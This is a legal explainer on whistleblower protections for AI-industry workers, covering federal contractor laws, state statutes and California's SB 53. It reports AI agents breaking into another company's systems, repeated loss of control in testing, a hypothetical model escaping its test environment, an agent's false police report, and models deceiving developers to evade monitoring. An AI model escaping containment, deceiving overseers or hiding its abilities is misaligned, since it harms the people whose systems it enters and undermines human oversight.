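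The same reasoning could apply to safety tests. OpenAI's published contract terms cite a Pentagon directive that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous weapons before use. A company that billed for such tests without doing them could be making false claims. A Senate bill from October 2026 would require more statements of this kind. According to Vincent, it would make companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon about their security and their models' worrying behaviour was still accurate.

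But the Act concerns deception. If the developer tells the Pentagon that its model can escape the test environment, and the Pentagon buys it anyway, there is no false claim to report, even though the danger remains.

### Laws for particular industries

Congress has also passed whistleblower laws industry by industry, often after a scandal or disaster. OSHA receives complaints under these laws, as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. Most of the laws protect reports to the employer as well as to a regulator. An AI worker's coverage usually depends on the product that contains the AI.

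| Law | What the worker may report | Deadline | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (15 U.S.C. 2087) | Violations of product-safety law | 180 days | A manufacturer hides from the regulator that its home robot can crush a child's hand |
| Motor vehicles (49 U.S.C. 30171) | Defects, breaches of safety standards, failures to report them | 180 days | A driving system misses pedestrians at night |
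| Aviation (49 U.S.C. 42121) | Violations of aviation-safety law | 90 days | An aircraft maker falsifies tests of its landing software |
| Nuclear energy (42 U.S.C. 5851) | Violations of nuclear-safety law | 180 days | A plant lets a model control safety equipment without the required approval |
| Consumer finance (12 U.S.C. 5567) | Violations of consumer-finance law | 180 days | A lender's chatbot lies about fees |
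| Antitrust (15 U.S.C. 7a-3) | Criminal price-fixing and similar agreements | 180 days | Competitors agree to set prices through a shared algorithm |
| Money laundering (31 U.S.C. 5323) | Violations of money-laundering and sanctions law | 90 days | A developer sells model access to a company under US sanctions |
| Workplace safety (29 U.S.C. 660(c)) | Hazards to workers | 30 days | A warehouse robot strikes staff |

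The motor-vehicle law comes closest to protecting reports of danger in general, because it covers reports of defects, and a car can have a dangerous defect while meeting every specific safety standard. It protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers. An engineer at a carmaker who reports that its driving software fails in heavy rain has a strong claim to protection. If the carmaker licensed the software from an AI developer, the developer's engineers would have to show that their employer counts as a parts supplier.

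The consumer-product law covers some dangers indirectly, by requiring manufacturers to promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. A company that conceals such a defect breaks the law even if no rule forbids the defect itself. Congress could similarly require AI developers to report dangerous capabilities.

The workplace-safety law covers nearly every private employer, but it is among the weakest of these laws. If the Labor Department declines to take a worker's case to court, she cannot sue under the law herself.

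An AI system that reads X-rays may count as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but no federal law specifically protects device makers' employees who report safety problems. A 2011 law protects workers in the food industry, which the FDA also regulates, but it does not extend to devices, and the consumer-product law excludes them. Section 4712 may cover an engineer who reports that the system misses tumours if the manufacturer sells to veterans' hospitals or receives federal research grants. If the manufacturer lied to obtain payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, she may have a claim under the False Claims Act.

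### Why general-purpose models fall between these laws

A company that releases a general-purpose model as software usually makes none of the products in the table. If its customers put the model into a car, a bank's website or a toy, the industry laws mostly regulate those customers and their suppliers. The consumer-product law applies to an "article" sold for use at home or in similar settings, and it is doubtful that a model running on a remote server is one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against software companies that deceive consumers, but the Act that created it has no whistleblower provision.

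The gap is wider because engineers find many of the most serious flaws before release, when nobody has built the model into a product. A worker who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is describing a danger that doesn't depend on any product.

The antitrust and money-laundering laws, by contrast, depend on what a company does and can apply directly to an AI developer. An employee could use them to report an illegal agreement with a competitor or a sale to a sanctioned buyer. Neither covers a report that a model escaped its test environment.

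### The engineer with and without a federal contract

If the San Francisco developer has no federal contracts or grants, none of these laws is likely to protect the engineer. She has found a flaw in an unreleased model that is not part of any regulated product. The flaw poses no obvious risk to her colleagues' health, and the company has made no claim for federal money. She could complain to OSHA only if she had reported a workplace hazard.

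Under a defence contract, section 4701 would let her report the danger without naming a broken law. Because she can reproduce the flaw, her main difficulty would be explaining why it threatens "public health or safety". A model that escapes and copies another company's files may cause expensive damage without physically endangering anyone. Her report would fit the standard much better if her tests showed that the same method would let the model enter a hospital's network and interfere with patient care.

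The company could best respond by arguing that its agreement with the Pentagon is an "other transaction", not a contract, or that she told only her team leader, who wasn't responsible for investigating misconduct. She could avoid the second problem by writing to the Defense Department's inspector general before the company dismisses her, but the first would remain because it depends on an agreement she may never have seen.

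## What do the states' general whistleblower laws cover?

Many states have a whistleblower law that applies to employers in every industry, including AI. These laws differ on whether they protect someone like the engineer in San Francisco, who has found a danger but no broken law. California's general law protects only reports of suspected violations. New York and Illinois also protect reports of danger, and New Jersey does so in part. Washington and Texas have no general whistleblower law for private employees.

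### California Labor Code 1102.5

Section 1102.5, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They may take it to a government or law-enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. They may also give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, but the section does not list journalists as recipients.

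The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters at AI companies, which pay some engineers to attack models and report the flaws they find. The section also bars employers from punishing an employee because they think she might report something later, and from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting violations. It applies to companies that use workers supplied by a labour contractor, as some AI developers do for data labelling.

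A separate, narrower protection covers employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. It applies only if the activity "would result in" a violation, and this part of the section does not mention reasonable belief. A California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who refuses to run an unsafe test therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who runs it and reports it.

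An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. The section does not prevent an employer from acting against someone who breaches trade secret confidentiality, and trade secrets could include the test results an AI engineer wants to report.

### What if the company already knows?

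Until 2023 it was unclear whether section 1102.5 protected an employee who told managers something they already knew. Managers at an AI developer often know about a danger before an employee complains about it, since they may have read the same test results or decided to run the test.

In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a unanimous opinion by Justice Goodwin Liu, the California Supreme Court settled whether a worker can "disclose" a violation that her employer already knows about. A bartender at an Orange County nightclub had complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeals court ruled that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew he had not paid her.

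The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employee can disclose a violation to someone who already knows about it, including the person responsible. The court reasoned that wrongdoers are often well placed to correct their own violations, and that a complaint may push them to do so. It also rejected any rule that would protect only the first employee to report a problem, since later reports can corroborate earlier ones. If five members of a safety team separately warn their managers about the same violation, the section protects all five.

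But the court also said that the employee's belief must be objectively reasonable, and that the section does not protect complaints that involve only "disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics", or other matters on which nobody could sue. An AI company that dismissed an engineer for objecting to a release date would probably describe her complaint as a disagreement over policy.

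### Is losing control of a model a violation?

The San Francisco engineer cannot name a law that her company is breaking. A lawsuit against OpenAI may have given her two.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

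The complaint relies on two California statutes. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is, broadly, something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Maintaining one is also a crime under the state's Penal Code.

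Section 1102.5 protects reports of suspected violations of any state statute. If the attorney general believes that testing dangerous models without adequate containment breaks these laws, an engineer could reasonably believe so too, report the flaw as a suspected violation, and claim protection. This is an inference from the lawsuit, which was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and no court has confirmed it.

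The attorney general's theory is especially useful to the engineer because it does not depend on a break-in. Section 1102.5 refers to information that discloses "a violation", which does not clearly cover an attack that might happen next month. But the complaint treats OpenAI's failure to secure and monitor its tests as a danger in itself. On that view, the violation is already under way when the engineer finds the flaw, even if no model has got out.

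A company could respond in several ways. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge might decide that poor containment is neither a nuisance nor an unfair practice. OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' computers, whereas the engineer has found only that a model could escape. One hacked company might not amount to a "considerable number" of people, although the attorney general argues that the company's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. The company could also cite *Kolla's* to argue that how much to spend on containment is a policy choice.

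The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had also misled people. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and then failed to follow its own policies. A false assurance like this could be a fraudulent business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, whether or not investors relied on it. Section 1102.5 also fills a gap in the federal securities laws. It can protect an engineer at a private company who reports suspected investor fraud only to her manager, because securities fraud violates a federal statute and the section applies even if her employer is not publicly listed and she never contacts the SEC.

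Similar suits may strengthen the argument at other companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, on behalf of four non-profit organisations, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same law. It cites incidents including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI under Florida's unfair-practices law and alleges that ChatGPT's effects on the public are a nuisance. Private groups' allegations are weaker evidence of what the law forbids than a state attorney general's, and the Florida case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Still, each suit makes it harder for a developer to argue that no sensible employee could have suspected a violation.

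The attorney general may also need employees' help. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives investigators information that she reasonably believes discloses a violation, though she would need to be careful about which documents she hands over.

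### New York Labor Law 740

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which FindLaw reproduces, protects an employee who reports something that she reasonably believes either breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so the engineer would not need to find a violation. The section applies the same danger standard that covers civil servants to private employers of any size in the state.

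New York's law was much narrower before January 2022, when an employee generally needed both an actual violation and a resulting danger. According to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, judges routinely dismissed cases in which the violation, such as tax evasion, had not endangered public health. The legislature made either condition sufficient and replaced the actual violation with a reasonable belief in one. The change helped people who report crimes that endanger nobody, as well as people who report dangers that break no law.

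The amendment also widened the definition of an employee, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021). Section 740 now covers former employees, as well as independent contractors who are individuals and don't employ anyone themselves. A freelancer hired by a developer to look for flaws could use it. So could a researcher who resigns and tells the state about a danger, if her old employer then warns other companies not to hire her.

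An employee may report to a supervisor or to a public body, a term that covers Congress, state legislatures, courts, the police, and federal, state and local agencies. A supervisor can be anyone with authority to direct her work, so telling her team leader is enough, though it might not be under the federal laws for contractors' employees.

Before going to a public body, however, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if:

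- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or hide the problem;
- the problem could endanger a child's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that someone would suffer physical harm because she told the supervisor; or
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The exception for imminent danger does not mention reasonable belief. An engineer who goes straight to the government because she thinks a model is about to escape might lose her protection if a court finds the danger was not imminent. She would be safer relying on the last exception, if she can show her supervisor had seen the test results and decided to carry on.

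She has two years to sue and may ask for a jury. The court can order the company to give her back her job, or pay her instead, and to cover lost wages and legal fees. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the company acted willfully or maliciously, award punitive damages. But if her case had no basis in law or fact, the court can make her pay the company's legal fees.

### The RAISE Act and New York's appeal to AI workers

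New York also has a law on the most advanced AI models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill as first proposed contained its own protections for employees. It would have let them seek an injunction against their employer and required developers to post notices about employees' rights, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

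It is less clear whether these protections became law. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill in late 2025, based on California's SB 53, and legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut before it became law (City & State New York, 2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) lists several provisions that negotiators had removed by then, including a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Employee protections are not on the list, which may mean that they survived or that legislators had already removed them. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) includes protections for employees who report safety concerns in its summary of the final amendments, signed on 27 March 2026. If that summary is right, the amendments are a 2026 state AI law with its own whistleblower terms, but one line in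 a wiki is weak evidence for a right that the original bill set out at length.

If legislators did drop the protections, they may have done so because section 740 already provides many of them. Once the RAISE Act is in force, section 740 will also protect employees who report breaches of it. A developer that hides a safety incident from the state will be breaking the law, so an employee who reports this will not have to show that the incident was dangerous.

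In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers and anyone else with inside knowledge to report unsafe or illegal practices without waiting for the RAISE Act. They can file complaints anonymously through a secure website, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her appeal mentions the RAISE Act, the SHIELD Act (a state data-security law), and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking). In November, James also announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

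An employee who accepts the invitation could still fail to qualify for protection under section 740. The attorney general's office is a public body, so unless one of the exceptions applies, she must first try to raise the problem with a supervisor. This condition applies even if her complaint is anonymous. If the company identifies her and fires her, it can argue that she never gave it a chance to fix the problem.

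### Is New York the only state that protects reports of danger?

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception among the states, but the Illinois and New Jersey statutes are exceptions too. Two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government call California's AI law the "high-water mark" of state protection.

An amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act took effect in January 2025. The Act now protects employees who report a practice they believe in good faith breaks a state or federal law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". They may report to a supervisor, an officer or board member of the company, or a government agency. Before the amendment, the Act did not protect most reports made only inside a company.

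Illinois law is more protective than New York's in some respects. An employee can report to the government without first telling the company. Her belief must be in good faith but, unlike in New York, it need not also be reasonable, so she is less likely to lose protection over an honest but careless mistake. Illinois also covers dangers to the company's own employees. An engineer in Chicago who found the escape flaw could report it to her manager or to a state agency without naming a broken law, although she would still have to explain whom the flaw endangers.

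New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act is harder to classify. Much of its wording is similar to that of New York's amended law, which a commentary for employers on JD Supra describes as closely mirroring it, but the New Jersey Act has no danger standard. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body only if they concern suspected violations, fraud or crime. A separate provision protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, a practice they reasonably believe is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety or welfare, or on the environment, even if the practice is lawful.

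Two decisions of the New Jersey Supreme Court suggest how this might apply to AI. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998), Mobil had dismissed one of its toxicologists after he told managers that petrol sold in Japan contained dangerous amounts of benzene and that they should stop selling it. The court upheld a jury's verdict in his favour, although the people at risk were in Japan. An AI engineer might likewise rely on safety policies from outside New Jersey, perhaps including California's.

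In *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014), a nurse who had complained about infections at the nursing home where he worked lost his case. He relied on the nursing profession's code of ethics and on the home's own handbook and statement of residents' rights, but the court found that none of these set a standard for how the home had to control infections. An engineer who says only that her company broke its own safety policy, or that a test violated professional ethics, could lose for the same reason. She needs an outside source that sets a fairly clear standard for what the company should have done.

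New Jersey also requires an employee to notify a supervisor in writing before going to a public body, unless she is reasonably certain that supervisors already know or she fears physical harm in an emergency. She has only one year to sue.

### Washington and Texas

Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington, and SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas. Neither state gives private employees a general whistleblower statute.

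Washington's main whistleblower statute covers state employees, and the problems they can report under it include dangers to the public. A computer scientist at the University of Washington could use it to report that a university project endangered the public, but a Microsoft engineer could not use it to report the same danger at her company. She would have to rely on statutes on particular subjects, such as workplace safety, or on the claims that Washington's courts have created.

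The Texas Whistleblower Act covers only public employees, and even their protection is narrower. It protects only good-faith reports, made to an appropriate law-enforcement authority, that a government body or another public employee has broken the law. Private employees have some protection in particular fields, such as health care, and Texas courts recognize a narrow exception to at-will employment for those fired for refusing to commit a crime. The state's AI statute, in force since January 2026, lets consumers complain to the attorney general online but does not protect employees of AI companies from retaliation.

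### Which state's law covers a remote worker?

AI developers often employ people far from their offices. An engineer may live in Seattle, report to a manager in San Francisco and test models on computers in Texas. Courts have no single rule for deciding which state's whistleblower law covers her, but they usually start with where she does her work.

In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), a case about flight crews, the California Supreme Court held that the state's rules on pay slips apply to people who do most of their work in California or, if they do not work mainly in any one state, have their base there. The court was interpreting a different part of the Labor Code, so the decision does not settle the reach of section 1102.5. A remote worker who does all her work in Seattle could argue that managers in San Francisco decided to dismiss her and that California should regulate what they do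 there, but she cannot count on a court accepting this.

New York's highest court took a similar view of the state's discrimination laws in *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010). An employee who worked in Atlanta said managers in New York had dismissed him because of his age. The court rejected his claim because the dismissal had not affected him in New York. If judges read section 740 the same way, an engineer in Seattle would need more than an employer based in Manhattan to use it. Section 740 does let an employee sue in the county where the company has its principal office, but that provision is about which court hears the case and may not extend the law to people who work outside New York.

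The table shows how these rules apply to an engineer who reports the escape flaw as a serious danger but does not allege that anyone has broken a law.

| Where she works | If she tells only her manager | If she tells only a state agency |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected by section 1102.5 |
| New York | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | The same, but only if an exception excuses her from telling her supervisor |
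| Illinois | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| New Jersey | Protected if she objects to the practice and it conflicts with clear public policy | Probably not protected |
| Washington | No general statute | No general statute |
| Texas | No general statute | No general statute |

An employment contract may choose another state's law, but that choice does not always change which protections apply. Section 925 of California's Labor Code stops employers from requiring people who mainly live and work in California to give up California law's protection in disputes that arise there, unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the term. If an engineer in Texas has a contract that chooses California law, the clause can determine how a court interprets the contract, but the court may still find that section 1102.5 does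 not cover work done in Texas.

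## What did California's frontier AI law add?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees only if they report a suspected violation of the law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, imposed new legal duties on the companies that train the most advanced models. Section 1102.5 now protects employees who report a suspected breach of those duties. SB 53 also protects a smaller group of safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The new duties and the protection for safety staff took effect on 1 January 2026.

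### Which companies does the law cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The total includes any later fine-tuning and the computing power the developer intends to use, so its staff can gain protection before it finishes training the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

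The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. The list is probably longer now, because developers have released several generations of models since. xAI probably counts as large too, because the test includes the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computing power they use, so an employee of a smaller developer may not know whether the law covers her employer.

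### New duties create new violations

Before SB 53, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights from theft, and manage the risks of models they use internally.

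SB 53 also imposes these duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases it. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.
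- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. A large developer must also be truthful about whether it follows its framework.

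Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is such a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees outside the safety team, so an accountant who discovers that her company never reported an incident can tell the Office of Emergency Services.

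The term "critical safety incident" covers less than it might seem to. A developer has to report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

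A near miss is therefore reportable only if it involves deception of the fourth kind.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

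OpenAI denied any breach. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

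If an OpenAI employee had read the framework as the Midas Project did and reported the release to her manager or the attorney general, she would have had to prove only that her reading was reasonable, not that it was right. OpenAI's admission of ambiguity would have helped her. She could also have supplied evidence that outsiders lacked, such as the results of the autonomy tests. OpenAI might have argued, citing *Kolla's*, that she was merely disagreeing with a discretionary decision. That argument is weaker than it would have been in 2025, because a large developer now has a legal duty to follow its framework.

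A company can reduce the number of possible violations by promising less in its safety framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety. The company may also rewrite its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that under the law, companies basically have to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If the plan is vague, an employee will struggle to show that the company has departed from it.

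### Catastrophic risks that break no law

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses such a danger. New York and Illinois have a similar danger standard but do not require a catastrophic risk.

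Section 1107, also on FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
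- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

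As the Institute for Law & AI points out, this excludes some serious dangers. A flaw that would kill 49 people doesn't qualify, nor does one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack may not qualify, however much damage it does, because a human is in charge.

The section also gives no figure for how likely the harm must be. An engineer who sees a 1 per cent chance that a flaw will kill thousands of people cannot be sure that a court would call the risk "material". The institute worries that this uncertainty will discourage reporting.

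A covered employee may report a danger without waiting for someone to get hurt. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's history, confused these two definitions when it reported that the law mostly protects employees only after an injury or death.

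### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, read narrowly, the definition might include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Read broadly, it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident.

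The wording gives some support to the broad reading. A developer must report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft causes death or injury, but the whistleblower chapter also covers thefts that cause only property damage. A security engineer who protects the weights is more obviously responsible for preventing financial loss than for preventing deaths. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

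### Whom may a covered employee tell?

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) identifies two ambiguities in this list. The law does not specify whether "Attorney General" means the state or US attorney general, or whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first ambiguity should cause little trouble, because the US attorney general is a federal authority in any case, and SB 53 requires "the Attorney General" to send California's legislature a yearly report on employees' disclosures, which must mean the state attorney general. The second is a real risk, and until a court settles it, a covered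 employee would be safer reporting to a federal agency than to a member of Congress.

The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although companies send it their incident reports. An employee who suspects a violation of the law may still report it to the office under section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency. An employee who wants to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law would do better to write to the attorney general.

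Reporting inside the company carries a similar risk. Section 1102.5 protects a report to any employee with authority to investigate, but section 1107.1 requires that colleague to be a covered employee too, which a compliance lawyer may not be. A worker reporting a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer if her own manager also receives the report.

Covered employees may use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. During the initial review, the office must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The public cannot obtain covered employees' reports through a public-records request, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing a report, he must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity,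 public safety and national security, but the law does not list the employee's identity among these considerations.

A report may also achieve little because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. His November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that he takes a broader view of his existing powers, at least where a company has lost control of its models.

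### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports. It also may not sign a contract that prevents them from reporting violations under section 1102.5. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can do this by keeping a notice on display at work and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by writing to each covered employee every year and obtaining an acknowledgement.

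Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic danger and breaches of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, so in practice it needs a system that lets the employee exchange messages anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

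This could help with the common problem of managers not passing on warnings. If the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the company would have had to tell its directors within three months.

But the channel may not keep an employee anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only a few people had access to the test results. The law also does not specify who must run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

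The channel also has a lower standard of belief than the protection against retaliation. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who makes an honest but careless mistake may therefore have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if the company identifies her and retaliates.

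### Going to court under section 1107.1

A covered employee can ask a state court for an injunction while her case is pending, for example to stop her employer from dismissing her. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the section. The court must consider whether refusing the injunction would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If the court grants it, the order stays in effect while the company appeals. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

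The section adopts the contributing-factor test and lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin notes that it does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages, and she expects litigation over what else an employee can recover. However, the section preserves remedies under other California laws. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that section 1102.5's penalty of up to $10,000 would deter a large frontier developer.

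### Four workers who know about the same flaw

Suppose tests at a large frontier developer in San Francisco show that its new model can escape its test environment and could then shut down a regional power grid for weeks, which would probably kill more than 50 people. Four workers know this, and each wants to report it.

| Worker | If the company is breaching its published framework | If the company is breaking no law |
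|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected by sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 | Protected by section 1107.1 |
| Product engineer | Protected by section 1102.5 | Probably not protected |
| Contract red-teamer | Protected if she legally counts as an employee | Protected only if she counts as a covered employee |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The safety evaluator is in the best position because her job is to assess this sort of risk. The San Francisco engineer also tests models, so she probably would be too if she worked for a frontier developer. She would still need evidence of the harm's scale. If her tests showed only that the model could copy another company's files, she might be unable to connect the flaw to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

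The product engineer builds features for customers and heard about the flaw from a colleague. Section 1107.1 protects the evaluator but not her, even though they know the same facts. She can still report a breach of the framework, as any employee can. If there is no breach, she could rely on the attorney general's untested theory that poor containment is itself unlawful, or persuade the evaluator to make the report.

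SB 53 does not cover contractors, including contract red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business of her own. An AI developer may find it hard to argue that testing AI models is outside its usual business, but the law has exceptions for some professional services and for contracts between businesses.

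Section 1107.1 does not protect the red-teamer if she works for an outside testing firm, because the firm is not a frontier developer. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records that Newsom signed legislation in September 2026 to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. More of the people who discover dangers may soon work for such organisations, which would make this gap more important.

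Section 1107 defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities and does not mention former employees, whereas New York's law expressly includes them. An employee fired for a report she made while working at the company can still sue. Someone who resigns, writes to the attorney general, and then learns that her old employer is warning other companies not to hire her has a harder case. Section 1102.5 does forbid a new employer from punishing her for a protected report she made in an earlier job.

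### How "employee" became "covered employee"

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the same newspaper.

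Whistleblower protection was one of the less controversial parts of the debate. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that an early version of SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047. On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced that he was expanding the bill to include transparency duties (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

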